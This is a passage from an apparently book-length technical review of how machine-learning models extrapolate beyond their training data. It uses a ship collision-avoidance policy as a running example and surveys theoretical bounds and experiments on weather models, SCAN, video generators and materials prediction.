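$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d \ln(2m') + \ln(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

to the bound, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the class can produce. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 100,000 inputs from each distribution, the correction alone is about 2, twice the largest possible error rate. Getting it down to 0.05 would take about 260 million inputs from each.

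The bound allows for concept shift only through $\lambda$, which nobody can measure without correct answers from the new distribution, so an engineer who lacks them has to guess it. On a river where the inland rules reverse the roles in a crossing, the inputs may look exactly as they do at sea, which would make the divergence zero. But if the policy has no input for the kind of water, any classifier that is right about a crossing in one place is wrong about it in the other. If crossings are 40 percent of encounters in both places, $\lambda$ is at least 0.4.

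Bounds for numerical predictions have a similar weakness. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, review bounds that add the distance between the training and test distributions to the ordinary error. If each of $d$ inputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training and now ranges from 0 to $1+\delta$, that distance is about $\delta\sqrt{d}$, and more training data does not shrink it. Yet when they trained networks to predict the weight of aircraft wings and the motion of a fluid, the error outside the training distribution kept falling as the training set grew, even where the distance was large. So a bound too large to be useful is not evidence that a model will fail.

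### Reweighting the training data

If the new conditions contain the same situations in different proportions, there is a more practical remedy. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's error by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

so that situations which will become common count for more. Suppose fast targets are 1 percent of encounters in the strait and 30 percent in the Atlantic. Each fast encounter then gets a weight of 30, and each of the others about 0.71. On average, the weighted error in the strait equals the ordinary error in the Atlantic, provided the correct actions are the same.

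The drawback is that a few examples carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb divides the number of examples by the average squared weight, which here is 9.5, so 10,000 encounters count as only about 1,050. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove guarantees that depend on the same average and hold even for unbounded weights, as long as the average is finite. But a finite average can still be far too large. If a single input with a bell-shaped distribution shifts by $k$ standard deviations, the average squared weight is $e^{k^2}$. This is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation and about 8,100 for a shift of three, which reduces 10,000 examples to the equivalent of roughly one.

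Importance weighting cannot correct for situations with no training examples, because it only reweights the examples it has. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted error is correct when the training support covers the support of the new data. Otherwise, the weighted error is too low for every classifier, because it omits exactly the error on the situations that training left out. If the training data included no fast targets in the strait, a policy could turn the wrong way for every one of them without changing its weighted score.

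In a small demonstration by Fang and colleagues, the points filled four squares, but the training data came from only the two on the left. Importance weighting worked in one version of the task and failed completely in another. Their method weights the examples from the region that the training and test data share, and adds labelled examples from the new region to the training set. It worked in both versions with one labelled point per square, but it requires collecting data from the new region.

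### What common models predict at 20 knots

Since the trials stop at 10 knots, each model's prediction for 20 knots comes from the way it continues past the data.

| Model | Above 10 knots | Stopping distance at 20 knots (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Rises with the square of speed | 1.0 |
| Linear continuation | Keeps the slope it had at 10 knots | 0.75 |
| Decision tree or nearest case | Repeats the answer for 10 knots | 0.25 |
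| Gaussian process with a short length scale | Returns to the average of the trials | 0.08 ± 0.15 |

With an obstacle 0.8 miles ahead, every model in the table predicts that the ship will stop in time, but the ship hits the obstacle.

A decision tree splits the inputs at thresholds and gives one answer for each region. The last region extends without limit, so the answer stays constant beyond the data. A nearest-case model copies the closest trial, which has the same effect. Shen and Meinshausen point out that this can be an advantage, because the predictions never leave the range of observed outcomes, but it is dangerous for stopping distances, which keep increasing with speed.

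A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions, the prior, and updates it with the data. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and in the most common kernel the correlation falls with the distance between the inputs. If the length scale, which sets how fast it falls, is 2 knots, then a speed of 20 knots is five length scales from the nearest trial. The correlation is then about four in a million, so the data barely change the prior there.

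Modellers often set the prior's mean and standard deviation to those of the data. For trials spread evenly from 0 to 10 knots, these are 0.083 and 0.075 miles. The model then predicts 0.08 miles at 20 knots, with a 95 percent range that ends at about 0.23 miles. Its uncertainty is much greater at 20 knots than at 10, but the size of that uncertainty is based on the slow trials, and the true value is 12 standard deviations from the prediction.

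A longer length scale would carry the curve further before it fell back, and a kernel built for quadratic functions would give 1.0. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) used Gaussian processes with more elaborate kernels, which extrapolated well. Their reported uncertainty rose and fell with the real error but was too small.

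### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Most of the neural networks in these proofs use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Units switch on and off as the network's input changes, which bends the network's output and allows it to fit the data. Because a network has finitely many units, they all stop switching far enough out in any fixed direction, and the output follows a straight line from there on.

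That argument does not establish how far out the straight part begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, do so for networks with two layers. Their Theorem 1 follows the network's output $f$ outwards from the origin of the input space in a direction $\mathbf{v}$. Between the points $t\mathbf{v}$ and $(t+h)\mathbf{v}$, the average slope is

$$s(t) = \frac{f((t+h)\mathbf{v}) - f(t\mathbf{v})}{h}.$$

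As $t$ grows, this slope approaches a fixed value $\beta_{\mathbf{v}}$ that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope is within any margin $\epsilon$ of $\beta_{\mathbf{v}}$ once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$, so doubling $t$ roughly halves the bound on its deviation.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that starts from random values and learns by infinitely small steps, an idealisation called the neural tangent kernel regime. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, real, finite networks also became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. The theorem does not require $\beta_{\mathbf{v}}$ to equal the slope at the edge of the data, so a real network may not predict exactly 0.75 at 20 knots.

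Using a different unit changes how a network extrapolates but does not remove the problem. Wei and colleagues note that networks of GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU, also become linear far from the training data, while networks of tanh units level off to a constant.

A second theorem by Xu and colleagues shows that a ReLU network converges to the true function everywhere, even outside the training range, as the training data grow, provided that the function is linear and the data surround the origin in every direction. If own ship sailed at 12 knots in every training encounter, the data contain no variation in speed, and the theorem doesn't apply even if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations harm extrapolation in the same way. When camels appear only in deserts, the data lack the combinations that would separate the camel from the sand.

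### Why confidence can grow with distance

A classifier usually computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1. With two answers whose scores differ by $g$, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. In a ReLU network, each score eventually changes linearly as the input moves farther in a fixed direction, so if two scores have different slopes, the difference between them grows without limit.

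Suppose the gap between the scores for "turn" and "hold course" is proportional to the target's speed. At 20 knots the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88 percent. At 40 knots the gap is 4 and the confidence is 98 percent. If a faulty sensor reports a speed of 80 knots, the gap is 8 and the confidence is 99.97 percent, although the input is nonsense.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that multiplying almost any input $x$ by a large enough number pushes a ReLU network's confidence in some answer as close to 1 as one likes. The proof requires only that no two answers have exactly the same slopes in any of the network's linear regions, and it is hard to imagine an ordinary trained network that violates this. Rescaling the confidences afterwards does not help, and neither does rejecting low-confidence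 answers, since these inputs get high confidence.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly apply to a policy that steers by camera, although Hein and colleagues also found noise images that networks classified with high confidence. Range and speed inputs have no upper limit unless the designer sets one.

Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular training points, gives nearly equal confidence to all answers when an input is far from all of those points. For other networks, engineers have developed separate detectors and special training methods to correct the overconfidence.

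### Building the right shape into the model

Every proof that extrapolation works adds an assumption about the function, the noise or the causes. The simplest is to assume the function's shape and build it into the model. If the designer gives the network the square of the speed instead of the speed, the true stopping distance is a straight line in that input, and extending the line to 20 knots gives 0.0025 × 400 = 1.0 mile. Below 10 knots the change makes little difference, because a network can learn the squared relationship from the speed alone.

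Xu and colleagues propose that some networks extrapolate in tasks that are far from linear because the nonlinear steps are built in, leaving only linear ones to learn. Finding the shortest route through a road network, for example, alternates between adding distances and taking the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained parts only have to learn the addition, which is linear. They prove this for a simplified case. The method depends on the designer knowing the right shape, and a square law that describes a hull's drag at 10 knots may not hold at 30.

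A weaker assumption is that the function is some polynomial of low degree. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, prove that the error of a low-degree polynomial in one region limits its error in another, even if the two regions do not overlap at all and importance weights are therefore useless. Wei and colleagues give a sharper version. They take the worst case over all functions $g$ in the class:

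$$\Gamma = \sup_{g \ne 0} \frac{\text{average of } g^2 \text{ over the new region}}{\text{average of } g^2 \text{ over the training region}}.$$

If the truth and the fitted model both belong to the class, so does their difference, and the mean squared error can grow by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. This factor depends only on the inputs and can be found by solving an eigenvalue problem. For trials spread evenly over 0 to 10 knots and predictions spread over 10 to 20, $\Gamma$ is about 14 for straight lines, 254 for quadratics and 5,900 for cubics. The typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, therefore grows by a factor of at most 3.7, 16 and 77, respectively. A quadratic fit with a typical error of 0.005 miles in the trials would have a typical error of at most 0.08 miles between 10 and 20 knots. If the class includes every function, $\Gamma$ is infinite, which is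 the same problem as with the three stopping curves.

Wei and colleagues tried this on five physical systems, each of which changes its behaviour at a critical point, as a magnet does at a certain temperature. They trained the models only on data from one side of that point. On four systems, a standard neural network's average error on the other side was 23 to 40 percent of the natural variation, against at most 12 percent for polynomials, Gaussian processes and a related method. On the fifth, a fluid heated from below, the network had the smallest error. The true temperature profile there does not depend on the strength of the heating, and the tanh network's output happened to level off. The bound held for all five systems, although only one of the true functions was exactly a polynomial of the assumed degree.

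Polynomials give no such protection for yes-or-no inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a function that depends on a single switch and is zero whenever the switch is off. If the switch was always off in training, this function and one that is always zero fit the data equally well. Similarly, if a policy has an input for fog but was trained only in clear weather, its training data don't determine how it should respond to fog.

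### Very smooth functions

Adcock and colleagues assume smoothness instead of a fixed degree. Their functions are holomorphic, meaning a power series reproduces them around every point, even for complex inputs. The values of such a function on one small interval determine it everywhere it is defined. In practice, though, small measurement errors can become enormous outside the data, so the proof also requires a limit on how large the function can get and a measure of how smooth it is in each input.

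With these conditions, the error outside the training range shrinks towards zero as noise-free data accumulate, for any new distribution inside a stated box. If training covered −1 to 1 in every input and the box extends to $\omega$, one version of the condition is

$$\left( \left(\omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}\right)^{3} - 1 \right) \|b\|_1 < \varepsilon.$$

The numbers in $b$ are smaller for smoother functions, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed allowance. The exponent 3 corresponds to an error that falls roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The first factor is 2.8 when the range is extended by a tenth and 51 when it is doubled, so doubling the range requires $b$ to be about 18 times smaller than extending it by a tenth does.

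A ship's response to its engine and rudder may be this smooth, so these theorems may support a learned model of ship motion. They do not cover a policy that has to apply the COLREGs, because which ship must give way switches abruptly when the other vessel's bearing passes the line between crossing and overtaking.

### Learning from noise in the inputs

Engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen, uses the noise in the training data to get information about the region beyond that data. Regression usually assumes $Y = g(X) + \eta$, in which random noise $\eta$ changes the output of the function $g$. Engression assumes $Y = g(X + \eta)$, in which the noise changes the input instead.

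Suppose the crew records a speed of 10 knots, but unrecorded variation means the ship was really moving at anything from 8 to 12. Some of the stopping distances recorded at "10 knots" are then those of a ship at 12 knots, and they reveal the curve beyond the last recorded speed. An ordinary regression averages this information away. Engression keeps it by fitting the whole distribution of outcomes. It trains a network $g(X, \varepsilon)$ that takes a random number $\varepsilon$ as an extra input, and minimises

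$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, |Y - g(X,\varepsilon)| - \tfrac{1}{2}\, |g(X,\varepsilon) - g(X,\varepsilon')| \,\right],$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a second random draw. The first term pulls the samples towards the data, and the second stops them from collapsing onto a single value.

If the true curve is smooth, always rising and not a straight line, and the noise is symmetric and never exceeds $\eta_{\max}$, then with unlimited data engression recovers the curve up to $\eta_{\max}$ beyond the training range. In the example, it would correctly find 0.36 miles at 12 knots. It helps much less at 20 knots, where, with a slope limit of 0.1 miles per knot, it reduces the extrapolation uncertainty only from 1.0 mile to 0.8 miles. Larger noise would extend the range over which engression can recover the curve.

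Engression depends on whether the noise affects the input or the outcome. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic curve with data at only two inputs and noise in the outcome. Engression then converges to the straight line through the two points. With trials at 5 and 10 knots, that line gives a stopping distance of 0.625 miles at 20 knots. This is wrong, but it is a definite and moderate answer, whereas ordinary quadratic regression on two inputs has infinitely many solutions. The training data allow a partial check of where the noise enters. If it affects the input, stopping distances should vary more where the curve is steeper, about twice as much at 10 knots as at 5.

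Shen and Meinshausen used real air-quality data to train models to predict one pollutant from another. They trained only on the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's readings, then tested the models at higher readings. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range, while ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting values gave widely varying predictions.

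Later work extends the idea. *ANGLE* (2026) adapts engression to outputs that are angles, such as a ship's heading, and relies on the same rigidity of very smooth functions that Adcock and colleagues use. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses noise in the inputs to predict the effect of combinations when the training data varied only one input at a time. An example is a policy trained on strong currents and on dense traffic, but never on both together.

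*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) describes a method for handling new tasks that does not rely on noise. The paper calls a task reachable if it equals a known task plus a change that also occurred between training tasks. If the training ships are 100, 150 and 200 metres long, a change of 50 metres occurs between them, so a 250-metre ship is reachable in one step but a 400-metre ship is not. The method still assumes that the same change has the same effect from a new starting point.

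### Rare extremes from an unchanged distribution

Extreme value theory makes an assumption about the tails of a distribution. Engelke and colleagues explain that, for most familiar distributions, the amounts by which a quantity exceeds a high threshold $u$ follow nearly the same formula:

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\gamma$ come from the moderately large values in the data, and the formula gives the probability of values larger than any on record. Suppose the data are wave heights, the threshold $u$ is 4 metres and $\sigma$ is 1 metre. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, 0.7 percent of the waves above 4 metres exceed 9 metres, but if $\gamma$ is 0.2, 3.1 percent do. Only the values above the threshold help to estimate $\gamma$, and there may be too few of them to distinguish the two cases.

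The formula gives the frequency of extreme inputs but not what the model should output for them. To estimate those outputs, Engelke and colleagues describe the progression method, which rescales input and output to a standard distribution. After rescaling, the relationship between extreme inputs and the typical output is often close to a straight line. The method's error is controlled only for inputs up to a limit that depends on the number of observations.

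### Relying on causes

Causal invariance is the assumption that an outcome keeps the same relationship to its direct causes when other conditions change. Suppose that in the training fleet, all ships with blue hulls also have propellers that stop them quickly. Hull colour then predicts stopping distance, but only as a shortcut that fails when another company paints its ships blue. A model that uses only speed, mass and propeller type still works. To separate causes from shortcuts, researchers usually need knowledge of the mechanism or data from several settings in which the shortcuts changed.

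The designer learns from this which inputs to use, but not how the curve continues. Speed is a cause of stopping distance in all the models that gave 0.75, 0.25 and 0.08 miles, yet their answers differ. Wei and colleagues similarly object that work that assumes a causal structure establishes when the answer beyond the data is determined, but does not quantify the error. The assumption also covers only causes that the model receives as inputs, so it does not help with the river rules if the policy has no input for the kind of water.

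## Experiments that withhold part of the world from a model

The three stopping curves in the previous section agree on every trial, so we cannot tell from the trials alone which one a trained model will follow above 10 knots. An experimenter can find out by removing a known part of the data, training a model on the rest and testing it on the removed part. A careful experimenter also trains a comparison model on a data set of the same size without the gap, because a model might do worse simply from having fewer examples.

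### Curves, graphs and gravity

Xu and colleagues trained feedforward networks, which pass numbers through layers of units from input to output, on known mathematical functions. They then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation in those predictions, whatever the network's depth, width or training settings. Because the predictions were nearly linear, the networks predicted poorly on quadratics, square roots and cosines. They did well on linear functions, unless one training input never varied or the inputs took only negative values.

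Networks of tanh units successfully extrapolated only one of the functions tested, tanh itself, and only when the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks of quadratic units extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones failed because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes.

Xu and colleagues also tested graph networks, which work on nodes joined by edges, such as ports joined by shipping routes. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours. A small feedforward network inside it processes each neighbour's numbers, and a fixed operation, usually a sum, combines the results. The tasks included finding the largest number of edges at any node and finding the shortest path. The test graphs had sizes, structures and edge lengths absent from training. Networks that combined results with a maximum in the first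 task and a minimum in the second had much smaller errors than networks that used sums. The choice made less difference on graphs like the training graphs, so a test on such graphs would give little reason to prefer either.

The third task was to predict how bodies move under gravity. Given each body's mass, position and velocity, the networks failed on masses and distances outside the training range. Xu and colleagues then supplied one more quantity for each pair of bodies $u$ and $v$:

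$$w_{(u,v)} = m_v\,\frac{x_v - x_u}{|x_v - x_u|^3}$$

This is the pull of $v$ on $u$, apart from a constant. It adds no information, since the network already had the masses $m$ and positions $x$, but it left the network only nearly linear steps to learn, and the errors outside the training range fell. DCPA and TCPA could help a ship's policy in the same way. A target approaching at 40 knots has an unfamiliar speed, but if it is on a collision course its DCPA is zero, as it would be for a slower ship.

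Networks with the right structure still needed varied training data to extrapolate well. When the task was to find the largest number of edges at any node, networks trained on rings and ladders extrapolated worse than those trained on trees or general graphs. Every node in a ring has exactly two edges, so the largest count never changes. For shortest paths, errors were largest when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

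### Drift toward a constant answer

Photographs and text consist of far more numbers than a stopping curve, and unfamiliar ones often have a different effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as such inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions tend to move toward a single answer. That answer is close to the best one available to somebody who cannot see the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

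$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$ is the training penalty for answering $f$ when the correct answer is $y_i$. If the penalty is the squared error, $f^*$ is the average of the training answers. For an ordinary classifier, $f^*$ lists the frequency of each answer in the training data.

They tested this on eight data sets of images and text. The unfamiliar inputs included rotated digits, photographs with added noise, and sketches of objects that appeared only as photographs in the training data. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. It scores 0.5 if it cannot tell them apart and 1 if it always can. The higher the score, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant answer. This held for three kinds of penalty and two kinds of network, but not for adversarial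 inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network.

Each layer of a network multiplies its features by weights and adds constants, called biases. In a trained network, the weights give large outputs mainly for the few combinations of features that the training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce other combinations, so the weighted part of the output is smaller, and it shrinks further with each layer until the biases dominate. Kang, Setlur and colleagues measured this shrinking in networks trained on digits and small photographs. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the constant that would minimize the training loss if the network ignored its input. They also proved that features can shrink this way in a simplified class of deep networks.

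This does not contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem about growing confidence, because rotating a digit leaves its pixel values within the usual range. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in a policy that uses both a camera and numerical speeds.

The drift toward a constant answer can be useful if that answer is cautious. Kang, Setlur and colleagues gave a model 1 point for naming an image correctly, −4 for naming it wrongly and 0 for abstaining. Naming the image therefore has a better expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 80 percent likely to be right. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one scores −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. A network trained to predict the points for each choice abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier, trained only to name images, almost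 never abstained. The two did about equally well on familiar images, but the network trained to predict points scored far higher on unfamiliar ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues cannot yet say when the drift can be relied on.

The constant answer may be a bad one for a ship trained to copy mariners. Suppose that recorded ships held their course in 95 percent of time steps. A classifier whose predictions drift toward the training frequencies will hold course in front of an unfamiliar vessel, with 95 percent confidence. A designer could make slowing down the default, but this would sometimes break the COLREGs, which require a stand-on vessel to keep its speed.

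### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a less contrived test than rotating digits, withholding events that forecasters care about. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then repeats the step from its own output.

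The full training set covered the weather from 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues made four more versions of it:

- One left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data.
- One left out the same number of samples at random but kept all the strong cyclones.
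- Two left out strong cyclones from a single ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set, from different random starting values, and tested all 25 on cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The networks trained on the full and the randomly thinned data forecast these storms fairly well, although they made them somewhat too weak, so losing a quarter of the data did no harm in itself. The networks that had seen no strong cyclone followed a storm's growth for about a day, until it neared the 988 hPa limit of their training data. Then the forecast growth slowed sharply, and the pressure barely went below 980 hPa. If the storm was already below 988 hPa when the forecast began, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day,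 they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output suggested an error.

None of this was visible in the usual scores. All three groups of networks were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and they forecast the paths of the strong cyclones about equally well. The error was confined to the intensity of the strongest cyclones, which are the rarest and the most important to forecast correctly.

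Removing the strong cyclones from only one basin did much less harm. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and did about as well as the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 storms. Networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also kept some skill in the Atlantic. The networks had apparently learned from cyclones in other basins, which surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly reveal the location.

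Even the data without strong tropical cyclones contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help the model with strong tropical cyclones. Temperature contrasts drive storms outside the tropics, while heat released by condensing water drives tropical ones, and the winds relate to the pressure differently. Similarly, a ship-steering policy would probably learn little about avoiding collisions from a tug coming alongside a tanker, despite the plentiful data at very short range, but it might learn a good deal from near-collisions in another strait.

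One popular remedy is to build physical laws into the network. Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecasts kept the balance between wind and pressure that approximately holds near the centre of real cyclones. Forecasts from the fully trained networks violated this balance about as badly as forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, so the violation does not explain the difference between them. Enforcing the balance might make the forecasts more realistic without making them better at unseen extremes.

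Sun and colleagues also discuss adding artificial storms to the training data, preferably from a physics-based model. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, make such storms by slightly changing the starting conditions of a real storm, running a weather model forward, measuring how far the result is from the desired extreme, and adjusting the conditions to bring it closer. The real Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but their simulated version turns west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and has a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The weather model is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core, and Hakim and Agrawal do not know how much this matters. A network trained on these storms would also learn any errors that result.

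Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an older model, partly because training a newer one 25 times would take much more computation. They expect the same weakness in other weather models that learn in the same way, but did not test this.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Recombination falls between familiar cases and wholly new ones. Every part of the situation appeared in the model's training data, but never all of them together. For example, a policy may have been trained on fast ferries crossing ahead and on tankers overtaking, but not on both at the same time. Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether neural networks can handle such cases, because people do so constantly with language. Someone who learns a new verb can immediately understand an instruction to do it twice.

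Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small test called SCAN. A network receives a command such as "jump left" and must output a sequence of actions, here a left turn and then a jump. A simple grammar generates all 20,910 possible commands from 13 words. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, the leading type for translation at the time, and withheld commands from training in several ways.

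With a random fifth of the commands withheld from training, the best network got 99.8 percent of them right. One network design was right on about 5 percent of new commands after training on 1 percent of all commands, 54 percent after training on 2 percent, and 93 percent after training on 4 percent. Most of the withheld commands closely resembled ones in the training set.

They then trained the networks on every command that needs at most 22 actions and tested them on those that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 percent right. The network that had done best across the experiments got 13.8 percent right. Nearly all of its correct answers were among the shortest of the new sequences, and all were for commands of eight or nine words. In training, the longest action sequences had always come from commands of that length. "Jump around left thrice" has only four words but needs 24 actions,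 and such a short command with such a long output did not appear in training. Giving the networks the correct output length raised the best score to 60.2 percent, so stopping at the wrong point accounted for only some of the errors.

In a third test, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, but included other verbs in all kinds of commands. According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks did very poorly on commands such as "jump twice". *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reports that specialised methods had since solved this problem, although conventional networks still struggled with it.

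The later success came from changing the training method to meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard transformer, the network type behind most language models, on a stream of small tasks instead of one fixed set of commands. Each task had a few worked examples and a new command, and the meanings of the words changed from task to task. Memorising that "jump" means a jump was useless, because the word might mean something else in the next task. The network had to work out each word's meaning from the examples and apply it in the new command.

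On the parts of SCAN and of a similar test that concern new words and new word combinations, the error rate was below 1 percent. Lake and Baroni also compared the network with 25 people on an invented language. The people gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time and the network 82.4 percent. On outputs longer than any in the examples, the figures were 72.5 and 77.8 percent. (They had trained the network to imitate human mistakes as well. When it gave its single best answer, the best of the trained networks made none.)

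Meta-learning makes using an unfamiliar word a familiar kind of task, because every training task requires it. The network may still fail on new sentence structures, which these benchmark tests left out. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability also appears in large language models without deliberate meta-learning. SCAN is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how quickly claims about what networks cannot do can become outdated when the training changes.

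### A moving ball, seen and unseen

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied constant answers, tested the same kind of model on familiar, recombined and wholly new cases in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. Developers hope that video generators will learn the laws of physics from video and could then serve as simulators for robots and vehicles. The group trained such generators from scratch on simulated videos of simple objects. The model had to generate the rest of a video from its first few frames.

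In the simplest task, a ball moves sideways at constant speed, and three frames are enough to work out that speed. Inside the training range, the largest model had an average velocity error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos, which is almost perfect because measuring velocity from a correct video gives an error of 0.010. For speeds and ball sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside that range. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and larger models did no better.

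The recombined cases used eight types of falling and colliding objects. Each scene contained four types, which allows 70 combinations, and the experimenters kept ten of these for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
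| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest set already included every pair of object types, so seeing all the pairs was not enough. Kang, Yue and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than volume. That is plausible, but the number of videos rose with the number of combinations, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the table does not separate their effects. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos in 24 percent of new cases, so model size mattered too.

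The experimenters also left gaps in the training data. In one test, the training videos showed balls moving at either 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4 units of speed. When the first frames showed a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down toward one of the two training ranges. The model mostly got the speed right when the gap was narrower or when a few speeds from the middle were added back, even with the same total number of videos. In a second test, two balls collided, and the experimenters removed square blocks from the grid of possible starting speeds. Errors were small when training data surrounded the missing block, but large outside the convex hull of the training speeds.

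The collision test supports the convex hull as a boundary, but the test with one ball does not. In the one-ball test, the model failed when the gap in the training speeds was wide, even though every speed from 1.25 to 3.75 is inside their hull. Distance from the nearest training example explains both results better, which agrees with what Bonnasse-Gahot found for image classifiers.

Further tests suggest that the models were copying similar training examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues trained one model on videos of fast balls moving right. When tested on slow balls, it made them move too fast. They trained another model on the same videos plus mirror images, in which the balls moved left. Given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes made it reverse direction after the first frames, apparently because the closest match in the training data was a video of a ball moving left. The added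 videos caused this reversal, which violates the laws of motion.

They also tested which properties the models use to match a new object to their training examples. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square in all 1,400 test cases, keeping the colour and changing the shape. Tests of other pairs of properties showed that the models prioritised colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. A ship-motion model with these priorities might move a slow red tanker at the speed of the fast red ferries in its training data.

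These were small models trained only on simple shapes, while commercial video generators are trained on far more data. But the survey *World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about current systems. Objects in their videos usually fall and collide as they should, although nothing in the models enforces physical laws.

### When the withheld material is not really new

An experimenter may also withhold something that makes little difference to the model. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which they removed a group of materials from the training data, such as all those containing a particular element. The models then had to predict properties of the missing group, mainly formation energy, the energy gained or lost when elements combine into a compound.

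Li and colleagues scored predictions $\hat{y}_i$ against true values $y_i$, whose average is $\bar{y}$, by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the test group's average scores 0. On one large database, a graph network scored above 0.95 for 85 percent of the missing elements, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68 percent. Neither model was trained on any compound of the missing element, so these results look like impressive extrapolation.

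Li and colleagues doubt that withholding an element from training forces a model to extrapolate. The models represent an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, and most elements are similar to others on those measures. When magnesium compounds were left out of training, about three quarters of them still fell in regions that other compounds covered well. One model instead read text descriptions and treated each element's name as an arbitrary label. It scored well on ordinary tests but was the worst in most of the tests that withheld an element.

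The models failed mainly on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The score was close to 0 for the 87 percent of oxygen compounds that lay outside the well-covered regions, and above 0.9 for the rest. Most of the errors were systematic, with all the models overestimating the formation energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds. The predictions were often still useful for ranking compounds. For oxygen compounds, the graph network's predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so a simple correction might remove much of the error if some true values were available.

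More training data made some failures worse. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials raised the average error on hydrogen compounds fivefold, while the error on familiar materials kept falling. The models had apparently adapted more closely to chemistry that did not apply to hydrogen. More data did help in the easy tests, so a developer who runs only those could wrongly conclude that more of the same data will solve the hard cases.

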